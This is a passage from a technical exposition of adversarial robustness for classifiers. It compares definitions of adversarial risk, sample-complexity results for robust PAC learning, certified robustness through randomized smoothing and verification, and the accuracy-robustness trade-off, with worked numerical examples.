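In the three-bit example, with the target x1 AND x2 AND x3 and one flip, the string 111 conflicts with every string that has one or two 1s. Accepting an error on 111 alone resolves every conflict, so the lowest possible constant-in-the-ball risk is 1/8. The always-0 function achieves this risk, while the target has a risk of 1/2.

Seen this way, it is less absurd that the always-0 function ranks first in the earlier table. Suppose the learner receives 111. The original could have been 111, 011, 101 or 110, and three of these have label 0. A learner that has to predict the original's label does better to answer 0, even though the true label of 111 is 1.

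### One label for the whole ball

The same idea underlies adversarial training, the most common practical defence, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed in a 2018 paper. For labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), the goal is to find the hypothesis h that minimises

(1/m) · Σᵢ max over z in B(xᵢ) of loss(h(z), yᵢ)

The adversary chooses the inner maximum and the learner chooses the outer minimum. In practice, a program searches around each training example for an altered input that the current network gets wrong, then adjusts the network to output the original label yᵢ there. Montasser describes this as an approximation to robust empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the hypothesis in a class that fails on the fewest balls in the sample.

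This loss needs only the hypothesis and one label per example, so it works on ordinary datasets, but its maximum over the ball can be hard to compute. Lange and colleagues note that finding it exactly is NP-hard for polynomials in the worst case, and that adversarial training protects only against the kinds of attack used during training.

Using one label for the whole ball also gives the learner information. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, describe the perturbation set as encoding a belief that all points near x share its label. Someone who lets the adversary change a few pixels tells the learner that such changes never alter what a picture shows. Constant-in-the-ball risk equals error-region risk if the belief is correct, but training pushes the classifier towards false labels if it is wrong. Ashtiani and colleagues concede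 that a learner cannot realistically know the right perturbation set.

To cover noisy labels, such as those of the scrawled digit, let D be a distribution over pairs (x, y) instead of inputs alone. The risk is then

Pr[some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ y]

If 70% of people read the digit as a 1 and 30% as a 7, any fixed answer is wrong at least 30% of the time. There is no longer a target that the learner can hope to match perfectly, so researchers distinguish two kinds of guarantee:

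- A problem is robustly realizable if some hypothesis in the class H has a constant-in-the-ball risk of zero. The learner must then reach a risk of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Agnostic learning makes no such assumption. The learner must reach a risk of at most ε above the lowest risk in H, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

A problem can fail to be robustly realizable even when the target belongs to H and every label is correct. In the three-bit problem, for example, no function has a risk below 1/8. Only the agnostic guarantee applies to such problems.

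### Any class of finite VC dimension

Feige and colleagues gave a learning algorithm for a finite class H and finite lists of alterations. Their bound on the number of examples is (1/ε⁴) · log(|H|/δ). For monotone conjunctions on 100 bits, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 7 billion examples, compared with the 7,232 that suffice for ordinary learning when the target is in the class.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, removed both restrictions. Their theorem uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters, meaning that its functions can produce every possible labelling of the set.

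The monotone conjunctions on three bits shatter the pair 011 and 101. The conjunction x3 labels both 1, x1 AND x2 labels both 0, x1 labels only the second 1, and x2 labels only the first 1. No set of three strings can be shattered, because it has eight labellings and there are only seven conjunctions, so the VC dimension is 2.

A class is PAC learnable in the ordinary sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Montasser and colleagues proved that every such class is also robustly learnable under constant-in-the-ball risk, in both the robustly realizable and agnostic settings. The result is distribution-free and holds for any perturbation sets, including infinite ones, as long as the learner knows them. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that no nontrivial class has a comparable distribution-free guarantee under error-region risk.

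However, the learner may have to output a function from outside the class. Ordinary learning never requires this, because it is enough to choose any hypothesis in the class that fits the sample best. Montasser and colleagues give an example in which this approach fails when there is an adversary.

Suppose 3m inputs all have label 1 and their balls do not overlap. Each hypothesis outputs 0 at m bad points, which lie in m different balls, and 1 everywhere else. No two hypotheses share a bad point, so the VC dimension is at most 1, because shattering two points would require two different hypotheses that output 0 at the first point.

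Now suppose the data are uniform over 2m of these inputs, chosen so that one hypothesis has all its bad points in the balls of the other m and therefore has zero risk. A learner with m examples sees at most half of the inputs that can occur. Any hypothesis it returns from the class has m bad balls, and it cannot tell which of the unseen inputs never occur. On average, at least half of the bad balls belong to inputs that do occur, so the expected risk is at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4. Combining one such class for every m gives a class of VC dimension 1 that no learner restricted to the class can robustly learn from any number of examples.

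A majority vote of any three different hypotheses solves the problem. At each point, at most one hypothesis is wrong, so the vote is right everywhere in every ball. The vote is the constant function 1, which is not in the class.

### How the proof works

The general proof also builds a vote. For the robustly realizable case, it goes as follows.

1. Choose a number k, proportional to d, such that k ordinary examples are enough to give a learner an error below 1/3 with some positive probability. For every group of k examples in the sample, find a hypothesis in H that is right throughout the balls of those k examples. This gives a finite list of candidates.
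2. Inflate the sample by replacing each example with all its permitted alterations, each with the original label. The inflated sample may be infinite.
3. Shrink it again by treating two altered inputs as interchangeable if every candidate gives them the same answer, and keeping one from each group. Because the VC dimension is finite, the number of groups is finite too.
4. Run a boosting algorithm, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one by repeatedly giving more weight to the inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong. Boosting needs a candidate with an error below 1/3 for any weighting of the inflated sample. Such a candidate always exists. By the choice of k, some k altered inputs are enough to bring the error below 1/3, and the candidate trained on their originals is right about all of them. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen candidates are right at every altered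 input.
5. Draw a small random selection of these candidates. With enough of them, the share that is right at any input changes by less than 1/18, and since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority is still right everywhere.

The vote is now right throughout every ball in the sample, but it also has to work on new inputs. For this the proof uses compression. Each candidate depends on only k examples, so a fairly small number K of examples determines the whole vote. Fix any K examples and suppose that the resulting vote has a risk above ε. It would then be right throughout the balls of the other m − K examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^(m − K). There are at most m^K ways to choose the K examples, so with probability at least 1 − δ the risk of the vote is at most

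(K · ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − K)

If 50 examples out of 10,000 determine the vote and δ = 0.05, the risk is at most about 4.7%. This is the earlier argument for finite classes, applied to choices of examples instead of hypotheses. It doesn't depend on the size or shape of the balls.

The number of candidates needed in step 5 depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension after inputs and hypotheses exchange roles. Here K is proportional to d · d*, and the number of examples needed in the robustly realizable case is, up to a constant factor,

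(d · d*/ε) · log(d · d*/ε) + (1/ε) · log(1/δ)

For linear classifiers, d* is roughly proportional to the VC dimension d. In general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10, so in the worst case this bound grows exponentially with d.

In the agnostic case, the learner finds the largest part of the sample on which some hypothesis in H is right throughout every ball, then boosts the robustly realizable learner on that part. The resulting vote makes no errors on those balls, so on the whole sample it fails on no more balls than the best hypothesis in H. Because the failure rate on the sample may be above zero, estimating the true risk takes more data, and 1/ε becomes 1/ε² in the bound, with some extra logarithmic factors.

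### The same number of examples as ordinary learning

The exponential bound was the best known until August 2026, when Montasser replaced boosting with bagging, a simpler method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains one classifier on each of many random resamples of the data and combines them by vote. In the robustly realizable case, the risk after m examples is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/m, where d is the VC dimension, so the number of examples needed grows only linearly with d.

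His proof relies on the same fact as the example with the bad points. A single hypothesis trained this way may err somewhere in the ball around a large share of new inputs, however much data it gets. But for most inputs, only a small share of the hypotheses err at any given point in the ball.

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, obtained the optimal rates for both kinds of guarantee. Up to constant factors, the number of examples needed is

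- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the robustly realizable case
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case

These bounds match the known lower bounds for ordinary PAC learning. The method trains a hypothesis on every subset of the sample and takes the majority vote, which is equivalent to voting over random subsets that keep each example with probability 1/2.

To sketch the proof for the robustly realizable case, we leave out each of the m examples in turn and let q be the number of examples whose ball contains a point that the vote of the remaining data misclassifies. We then pick one such point for each of the q examples.

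1. At each of these points, at least half of the hypotheses trained without the example are wrong. Half of all subsets leave the example out, so at least a quarter of all subsets lead to an error there.
2. It follows that at least one subset in 16 produces a hypothesis that is wrong at q/5 or more of the points.
3. When q is larger than d, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q points, where e ≈ 2.718. At least one pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from a large share of the subsets.
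4. A hypothesis is right throughout the ball of every example it was trained on. Every subset behind that pattern must therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so.

Steps 3 and 4 can both hold only if 2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d. The left side grows much faster than the right, so q is at most 60d. The learner is as likely to err on a new input as on an example left out of the sample, so the expected risk is at most 60d/m. With d = 10, 60,000 examples bring the bound to 1%, whatever the perturbation sets are.

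Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the distribution-free setting. Their conclusion compares worst cases over distributions, and on a particular distribution robust learning can need many more examples. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues on data from two bell-shaped clusters in n dimensions, where a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning but robust learning needs at least about √n/log n.

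The 2019 method needs a number of robust training runs that grows like m^d, while bagging needs only about d*. Montasser proved that bagging's number of runs cannot be improved in general, because for some classes a learner that uses fewer than d* runs has a risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even with unlimited data. The theorems assume that each run finds the best hypothesis in the class exactly, which adversarial training of a neural network does not guarantee.

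### Choices hidden inside the definition

Constant-in-the-ball risk on bit strings can be computed by counting. For continuous inputs, the definition leaves several details open, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) examines when they matter.

Definitions also differ at the edge of the ball. Suppose the inputs are real numbers and a classifier outputs 1 on the interval of numbers above 0 and up to 1. An input with label 0 fails if the adversary can move it into this interval. If the adversary can move inputs by at most ρ, the failures are the inputs above −ρ and up to 1 + ρ. Some definitions instead count every input within distance ρ of the interval, which adds −ρ, even though the adversary can move that input only as far as 0, where the classifier is still right. Others require a distance strictly below ρ, which removes 1 + ρ.

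If the data have a probability density, single points have probability zero and all three versions give the same risk. On bit strings, however, distances are whole numbers, so a strict inequality allows the adversary one fewer flip. With a budget of 1, the adversary could not flip any bits, and the risk of the target in the three-bit example would fall from 1/2 to 0.

A more technical problem is that the risk may be undefined, because probability theory assigns probabilities only to "measurable" sets. Pydi and Jog prove that even when the region where a classifier outputs 1 is a Borel set, the usual kind of measurable set, the set of inputs from which the adversary can reach that region may not be a Borel set. They fix this by extending the probability distribution to a larger family of sets. In ordinary space, the Lebesgue measurable sets are enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri assume that the problem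 does not arise.

Researchers also define the adversary in different ways. In the definition so far, the adversary chooses the worst z for each input separately. In two others, it must commit to a function or a random rule that moves each input by at most ρ. In a fourth version, the adversary replaces each class's distribution with another that it can reach without moving any probability further than ρ. This version comes from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

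Pydi and Jog prove that choosing point by point, committing to a function and shifting the distributions all give the same risk when there are two labels, the extended family of measurable sets is used and the decision region is a Borel set. For Lebesgue-measurable regions in ordinary space, they prove that choosing point by point and shifting the distributions agree. If the data also have densities, all the versions agree, including the one that adds the edge point. For general loss functions, the versions agree if the loss at any point is never lower than the limit of its values nearby. These results concern constant-in-the-ball risk and do not make it equal to error-region or prediction-change risk.

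### When the target itself has a high risk

The link to optimal transport gives an exact formula for the best possible risk when the two labels are equally common:

best risk = (1 − T)/2

Here T is the smallest share of probability that has to travel further than 2ρ to turn the distribution of one class into that of the other. For example, let inputs with label 0 be uniform between 0 and 1, inputs with label 1 be uniform between 1 and 2, and ρ = 0.1. The 20% of class 0 between 0.8 and 1 can move a distance of 0.2 to the stretch between 1 and 1.2. The remaining 80% has to travel further, so T = 0.8 and the best risk is 10%. The target, which switches labels at 1, has this risk because 10% of all inputs lie within 0.1 of the switch.

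The main objection to constant-in-the-ball risk is that even the target can have nonzero risk. In this example, the target is as good as any classifier can be but still has a risk of 10%. In the three-bit example, it is worse than a constant classifier. Pydi and Jog accept this because even a perfect classifier has to make errors when an adversary can disguise one class as the other.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare a classifier's constant-in-the-ball risk with the lowest ordinary error that any classifier could reach. The difference is always at least half of, and at most equal to, the sum of the classifier's excess ordinary error and its prediction-change risk. In the worst case, some of this difference remains even for a learner that knows the distribution exactly, so more data cannot eliminate it.

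When the more likely label switches in a narrow region and then switches back, a classifier that ignores the region makes ordinary errors inside it, while one that follows the switch is vulnerable to attack on every input near the region's edges. If the region is narrow enough compared with the perturbation budget, ignoring it gives a lower adversarial risk. The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk therefore ignores narrow label changes that the most accurate classifier would follow, which is one source of the dispute over whether accuracy and robustness conflict.

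Defenders of the definition reply that the theorem does not guarantee recovery of the target. The agnostic guarantee is relative to the lowest risk in the class, so if even the best hypothesis often fails, the learner may too. The guarantee is therefore consistent, but its usefulness depends on the class. On the three-bit problem, the best monotone conjunction is the target itself, with a risk of 1/2, so the learner is guaranteed only a risk close to 1/2 or below. Adding the always-0 function to the class lowers the guaranteed risk to about 1/8, but a learner can then meet the guarantee by outputting 0 on every input.

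Montasser and colleagues give an extreme example in which the class contains every function on an infinite set and the adversary can turn any input into any other. The class has infinite VC dimension but is easy to learn robustly, because only the two constant functions are worth considering. If one of them has zero adversarial risk, a single labeled example is enough to identify it.

Every parity function that depends on at least one bit has a risk of 1, whatever the distribution and the labels. The lowest risk in this class is therefore 1, so a learner can meet the agnostic guarantee without looking at any data.

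## The case for measuring changes of prediction

Measuring prediction-change risk requires no labels, because it only compares the classifier's predictions on original and altered inputs. Anyone with the classifier and some unlabelled photographs can search for small changes that alter its prediction.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they treated the problem as one of stability. For an image x and a chosen label l, they looked for the smallest change that makes the network predict l, a task they noted is trivial if the network already predicts l at x. The true label of x matters only for their motivation, which was that an accurate network should withstand tiny changes because such changes cannot alter what an image shows.

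### What a certificate guarantees

A successful attack proves that a prediction is unstable, but a failed attack does not prove that it is stable. A certificate proves stability by showing that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a ball around the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which always determine whether some permitted change alters the prediction, from conservative methods, which either certify the input or decline to answer, and may decline even when the prediction is stable.

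Neural network verification checks the behavior of the network itself. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a typical problem as a network, one test image, a threshold for the change to each pixel value and a time limit. The program must prove that no image within the threshold receives any other class, or find one that does. The winner solved 3,164 problems and gave one incorrect or unsupported answer, while the fourth-placed program solved 2,637 and gave 94.

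Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network by building a new classifier g from it. The answer of g at x is the class that the original network f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. Cohen and colleagues certify g at x as follows:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common class.
2. Run f on another 100,000 noisy copies and compute a lower bound p on the probability of that class. The bound is correct with 99.9% confidence.
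3. If p is above 1/2, certify that g gives this class at every input closer to x than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is derived from how quickly an adversary could reduce the probability of the top class. The worst case is a linear classifier f whose boundary is perpendicular to the adversary's change. A change of length t then lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as t is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. A change of that length could alter one pixel by 163 of its 255 levels, or 100 pixels by 16 levels each.

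No step uses the true label. If g labels a photograph of a cat as a dog and p is 0.9, the radius is 0.64, the same as for a correct answer. The certificate therefore does not show whether the class is right at x or elsewhere in the ball. It applies only to this input and radius, and to g, not f. Even g is slightly less dependable in use than the certificate suggests, because a program can only estimate g's answer by sampling. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary could stay within the radius and still make the top two classes so close that the program abstains.

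### Splitting constant-in-the-ball risk in two

Stability and accuracy fit together exactly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split constant-in-the-ball risk into two parts:

constant-in-the-ball risk = err(h) + Pr[h(x) = c(x) and some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x)]

They call the second part the boundary error. It is the chance that an input is correctly classified but close enough to the decision boundary for the adversary to push it across. The derivation takes two lines:

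- If h(x) ≠ c(x), the input fails without any alteration, since x is in its own ball. These inputs contribute err(h).
- If h(x) = c(x), then "h(z) ≠ c(x)" and "h(z) ≠ h(x)" are the same condition. These inputs contribute the boundary error.

In the three-bit example, with the target x1 AND x2 AND x3 and one flip, the parts add up as follows:

| Hypothesis | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Constant-in-the-ball |
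|---|---|---|---|
| h = c | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| always 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| x1 AND x2 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 3/4 |

For the hypothesis x1 AND x2, flipping one bit can change the prediction at six of the eight strings, so the prediction-change risk is 6/8. The hypothesis already misclassifies one of the six, 110. Excluding that string avoids counting it twice and gives a boundary error of 5/8.

Zhang and colleagues used the split to design a training method called TRADES. Let the labels y be −1 and +1, let f(x) be a score whose sign is the prediction, and let φ be a penalty that is large for negative numbers and small for positive ones. TRADES minimises the average of

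φ(f(x) · y) + max over z in B(x) of φ(f(x) · f(z) / λ)

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second, which doesn't use the label, penalises a score that changes sign somewhere in the ball. A smaller λ gives more weight to stability. The method reached about 57% accuracy against attackers with full access to the network, compared with at most about 47% for the defences in an earlier survey.

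Because the second term needs no labels, a learner could in principle apply it to unlabelled data as well. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats the argument that learning to be stable should not inherently require labels. It also describes a drawback of TRADES, whose second term applies to every input, while the boundary error covers only inputs that the classifier gets right. At 110, for example, where x1 AND x2 wrongly outputs 1, the term pushes the neighbouring strings 010 and 100 towards 1 too, although their true label is 0. A later method, MART, treats misclassified inputs separately, so it needs labels again.

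### A limit that applies to perfect classifiers

Prediction-change risk also has its own impossibility result. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that under certain conditions every classifier changes its answer close to most inputs. Their main bound rests on three assumptions:

- A generator produces each image from d independent random numbers, each with a standard bell-curve distribution. Together, the numbers form the latent vector.
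- The generator is smooth. In the simplest version, moving the latent vector by a distance t moves the image by at most L · t.
- The classifier gives no class to more than half of the images.

The share of images whose prediction changes within a distance η is then at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this is about 83%. If L = 1 and the images are scaled to a typical length of about √d, a distance of 2L is about 20% of that length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

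The proof is a Gaussian version of the isoperimetric argument for bit strings, but it expands a different set. The argument for bit strings expands the error region, which is empty if the classifier is perfect. Fawzi and colleagues instead take each predicted class in turn and expand the set of all inputs that receive some other class. By the third assumption, this set has probability at least 1/2, however accurate the classifier is. With two equally common classes, expanding one by a distance t in the latent space gives a set with probability at least Φ(t), so the part of the other class within t of the boundary has probability at least Φ(t) − 1/2. Adding the bounds for both classes gives 2Φ(t) − 1, or 95.4% for t = 2.

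A simple case reaches this figure exactly. Let the inputs be 10,000 independent standard normal numbers, let the true label be 1 if the first number is at least 0, and let h = c. A typical input has length 100, but changing the first number by slightly more than 2 can change the prediction for 95.4% of inputs. The classifier is still right every time, because the true label changes with the prediction. This is why Diochnos and colleagues stress that the bound limits how stable any reasonably balanced classifier can be, including the target, but does not guarantee misclassification.

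That limit matters for photographs only if they satisfy its assumptions. Fawzi and colleagues observe that if small changes rarely fool people, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space, because such a generator would make the bound apply to human vision too.

They also compared the bound with real networks on images from a generator with 100 latent numbers, trained on CIFAR-10. They could use generated images because the measurement needs no true labels. For a quarter of the images, the bound guarantees a changed prediction within 10% of the typical image length. For an accurate network with an error rate of 3.9%, the corresponding distance was 0.02%. Adversarial training increased it to 0.2% but raised the error rate to 16%. The networks were therefore at least 50 times more fragile than the bound requires, so the bound does not explain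 most of their weakness.

### The constant classifier

A function that always outputs 0 has a prediction-change risk of 0 for every distribution and every budget. If low prediction-change risk were the whole goal, every problem would be learnable without data, since the learner could output this function and stop. The objection is decisive against using the measure alone. (The bound of Fawzi and colleagues does not contradict it, because the third assumption excludes constant functions.)

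Milder versions occur in practice. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on handwritten digits with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. As the penalty increased, test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% to 20%, but the models became harder to fool. The average change per pixel needed to make every training digit fail rose from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers who certify classifiers reply that they do not judge them by stability alone. Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate at the chosen radius. Their ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49%. A constant classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, would have a prediction-change risk of 0 but a certified accuracy of 10%.

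By the split above, certified accuracy is a lower estimate of 1 minus the constant-in-the-ball risk. Prediction change supplies the part that requires a proof, and the test labels supply the rest. Ladner and colleagues list standard accuracy, certified accuracy and timeouts for networks that were trained to be easy to certify. A misclassified image needs no search, because it is its own counterexample, so the timeouts must concern images that the network gets right. The CIFAR-10 results then divide like this:

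| Network and budget | Wrong without attack | Right, but an attack exists | Right, undecided after 1,000 seconds | Right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 16.46% | 10.92% | 6.58% | 66.04% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 14.63% | 10.76% | 14.33% | 60.28% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 42.81% | 20.36% | 1.34% | 35.49% |

The standard network has higher certified accuracy than the wide one at a perturbation radius of 2/255, 66.04% compared with 60.28%. But certified accuracy is only a lower bound on true robust accuracy, which could be as high as 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide one. The wide network might therefore be more robust but harder to verify.

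Certified accuracy also has a ceiling if some images have uncertain labels. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate this ceiling at 67.49% for CIFAR-10, when the best existing method had reached 62.84%. The best model in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% accuracy under attack, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate unless those attacks miss many failures.

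Requiring accuracy as well as stability does not always prevent a constant classifier from outscoring the target. In the three-bit example, with a perfect verifier, the always-0 function would have a certified accuracy of 7/8 and the target only 1/2. Constant-in-the-ball risk also ranks the always-0 function higher.

The average certified radius, another common way of combining the two, is worse. It is the mean radius over a test set, counting a wrong prediction as a radius of 0. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a constant classifier can make this average arbitrarily large, given enough noisy samples. They compare two classifiers on a problem with two equally common labels and σ = 1. The first always predicts the same label, so it is wrong on half the inputs. The second is right on every input, with a probability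 of 0.9 under noise.

| Noisy samples per input | Constant classifier | Classifier that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 samples, the constant classifier always has the larger average radius. With the usual 100,000, its average is about 1.9, while the other classifier's stays below 1.29. The radius grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, so a few extremely stable inputs can outweigh many misclassified ones. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to the average as raising the radius from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one.

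Sun and colleagues found ten papers at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that adapted their models for smoothing and claimed the best results so far. Seven based that claim on the average radius alone. To test how misleading this measure could be, Sun and colleagues trained a network by discarding hard images partway through and concentrating on the easy ones, and it set a new record for the average radius on CIFAR-10. They recommend abandoning the average and reporting how the probability of a correct answer under noise is distributed across the test set.

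## The case for counting only errors that leave the true label unchanged

Certified accuracy combines accuracy with stability, but the two can conflict. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data on which any classifier that correctly labels nearly all unaltered inputs must mislabel most inputs altered by an adversary. Supporters of label-preserving risk reply that most of those errors should not count, because the adversary has changed the input's true label.

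### Data on which accuracy and robustness conflict

In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, the labels −1 and +1 are equally common. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals the label with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- Each weak feature is η times the label, plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation 1.

Let d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time, but the noise largely cancels in the average of all 10,000. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its expected value is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right for 99.87% of inputs.

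Now suppose the adversary can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label moves their average to three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the classifier that uses the average is right only 0.13% of the time. A shift of 0.06 cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right for 95% of inputs with or without the attack.

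The theorem covers every classifier, including one that knows the distribution exactly. If its ordinary error is at most δ, its accuracy against this adversary is at most 19δ. The proof compares how often the strong feature conflicts with the weak ones:

1. In unaltered data, the strong and weak features indicate the same label for 95% of inputs, and that label is right. For the other 5% they conflict, and the weak features are right.
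2. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Now the two conflict for 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. For the other 5%, both indicate the wrong label.
3. Let a be the chance that the classifier follows the strong feature when the two conflict, and b the chance that it contradicts both when they agree. Its ordinary error is 0.05a + 0.95b, and its accuracy under attack is 0.95a + 0.05b, which is at most 19 times the ordinary error.

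A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy the bound is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in neural networks. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.93% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.20% to 79.57%. But when training data were scarce, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly for handwritten digits.

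### A reference classifier decides which changes count

Suggala and colleagues wrote *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* partly in reply. They argue that the conflict arises because constant-in-the-ball risk penalises a classifier for changing its answer even when the true label has changed. They also point out that people seem to recognise images both accurately and robustly.

Their version of label-preserving risk puts a reference classifier g in place of the target. Write 1[...] for a quantity that is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The adversarial risk of h is then the average over x of

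max over z in B(x) with g(z) = g(x) of ( 1[h(z) ≠ g(x)] − 1[h(x) ≠ g(x)] )

The second term subtracts ordinary errors. The learner minimises err(h) + λ · (adversarial risk), where λ ≥ 0 sets the weight on robustness.

Suggala and colleagues mainly study the case in which g is a Bayes optimal classifier, which gives each input its more probable label and so has the lowest possible ordinary error. They prove that if h may be any measurable function, every minimiser of the combined objective is also Bayes optimal, whatever λ is. The adversarial risk is never negative, because the adversary can always leave x unchanged, and it is 0 when h = g. So g minimises both terms, and any other minimiser must have the same ordinary error as g. The theorem assumes that inputs whose two labels are equally likely have probability zero. For the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for counting errors, it also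 assumes that the probability of label 1 stays at least some fixed distance from 1/2.

In the example with 10,000 weak features, the Bayes optimal classifier outputs the sign of 2.94 times the strong feature plus 0.06 times the sum of the weak ones. Its ordinary accuracy is about 99.95%, which the attack cuts to about 0.6%. Its adversarial risk as Suggala and colleagues define it is still 0, because the classifier gives the altered input the label that such inputs normally have. In unaltered data, an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features look like −1 almost always has the label −1.

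The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. Suggala and colleagues justify their choice by noting that people usually supply the labels, so the human is the Bayes optimal classifier. But Tsipras and colleagues observe that people are less accurate than machine learning models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

If the reference uses only the strong feature, the attack on the weak features never changes its label. Every resulting error then counts, and the Bayes optimal classifier now has an adversarial risk of about 94%. The classifier that uses only the strong feature has an adversarial risk of 0 and an ordinary error of 5%, so it has the lower combined objective when λ exceeds about 0.05. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off returns when the reference is not Bayes optimal. Increasing λ moves the solution from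 the most accurate classifier towards the reference.

### Why ordinary training is still not enough

Suggala and colleagues show that adversarial training can be needed even when the most accurate classifier is also the most robust, because a nearly optimal classifier can be very fragile.

In a simple example, the inputs of each class form a Gaussian cluster with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 3, and differ only in a few features. Another 10,000 features are pure noise. The Bayes optimal classifier ignores the noise and has an error of 0.13%. A linear classifier that also gives each noise feature a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 has an error of 0.22%, so an ordinary test would barely distinguish the two.

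An adversary who changes every irrelevant feature by 0.18 can shift the second classifier's score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.18 = 18. A typical score is 9, so the attack succeeds on more than 99% of inputs. The reference does not depend on the irrelevant features, so its label stays the same and these errors count even under the narrower definition.

If the irrelevant features are always 0 in the data, the two classifiers have the same ordinary error, so a learner cannot distinguish them even with unlimited data. Suggala and colleagues prove that in this case gradient descent from a random start converges to a classifier with an adversarial risk of at least 95%.

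### How much accuracy a fixed budget costs

Suggala and colleagues also identify when constant-in-the-ball risk causes no conflict. If some Bayes optimal classifier gives one label throughout the ball around almost every input, minimising the combined objective with this risk also produces a Bayes optimal classifier. If no Bayes optimal classifier does this, the minimisers stop being Bayes optimal once λ is large enough.

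They checked this on data from two squares separated by a gap of width 2, with 30% of the labels in each square flipped. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 examples had the lowest possible error, 30%, for every budget up to 1, half the width of the gap. With larger budgets and a large λ, the error could rise above 30%. They were unsure whether photographs satisfy the condition at the budgets researchers normally use, although user studies by Mahmood Sharif and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 does not at larger budgets.

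Supporters of a fixed budget reply that the loss of accuracy is often smaller than it looks. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the region where the classifier with the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk outputs 1 with the region where the Bayes optimal classifier does. When the budget ε is small, the distance between the two regions is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. These bounds require both labels to have continuous densities, and the difference between the densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

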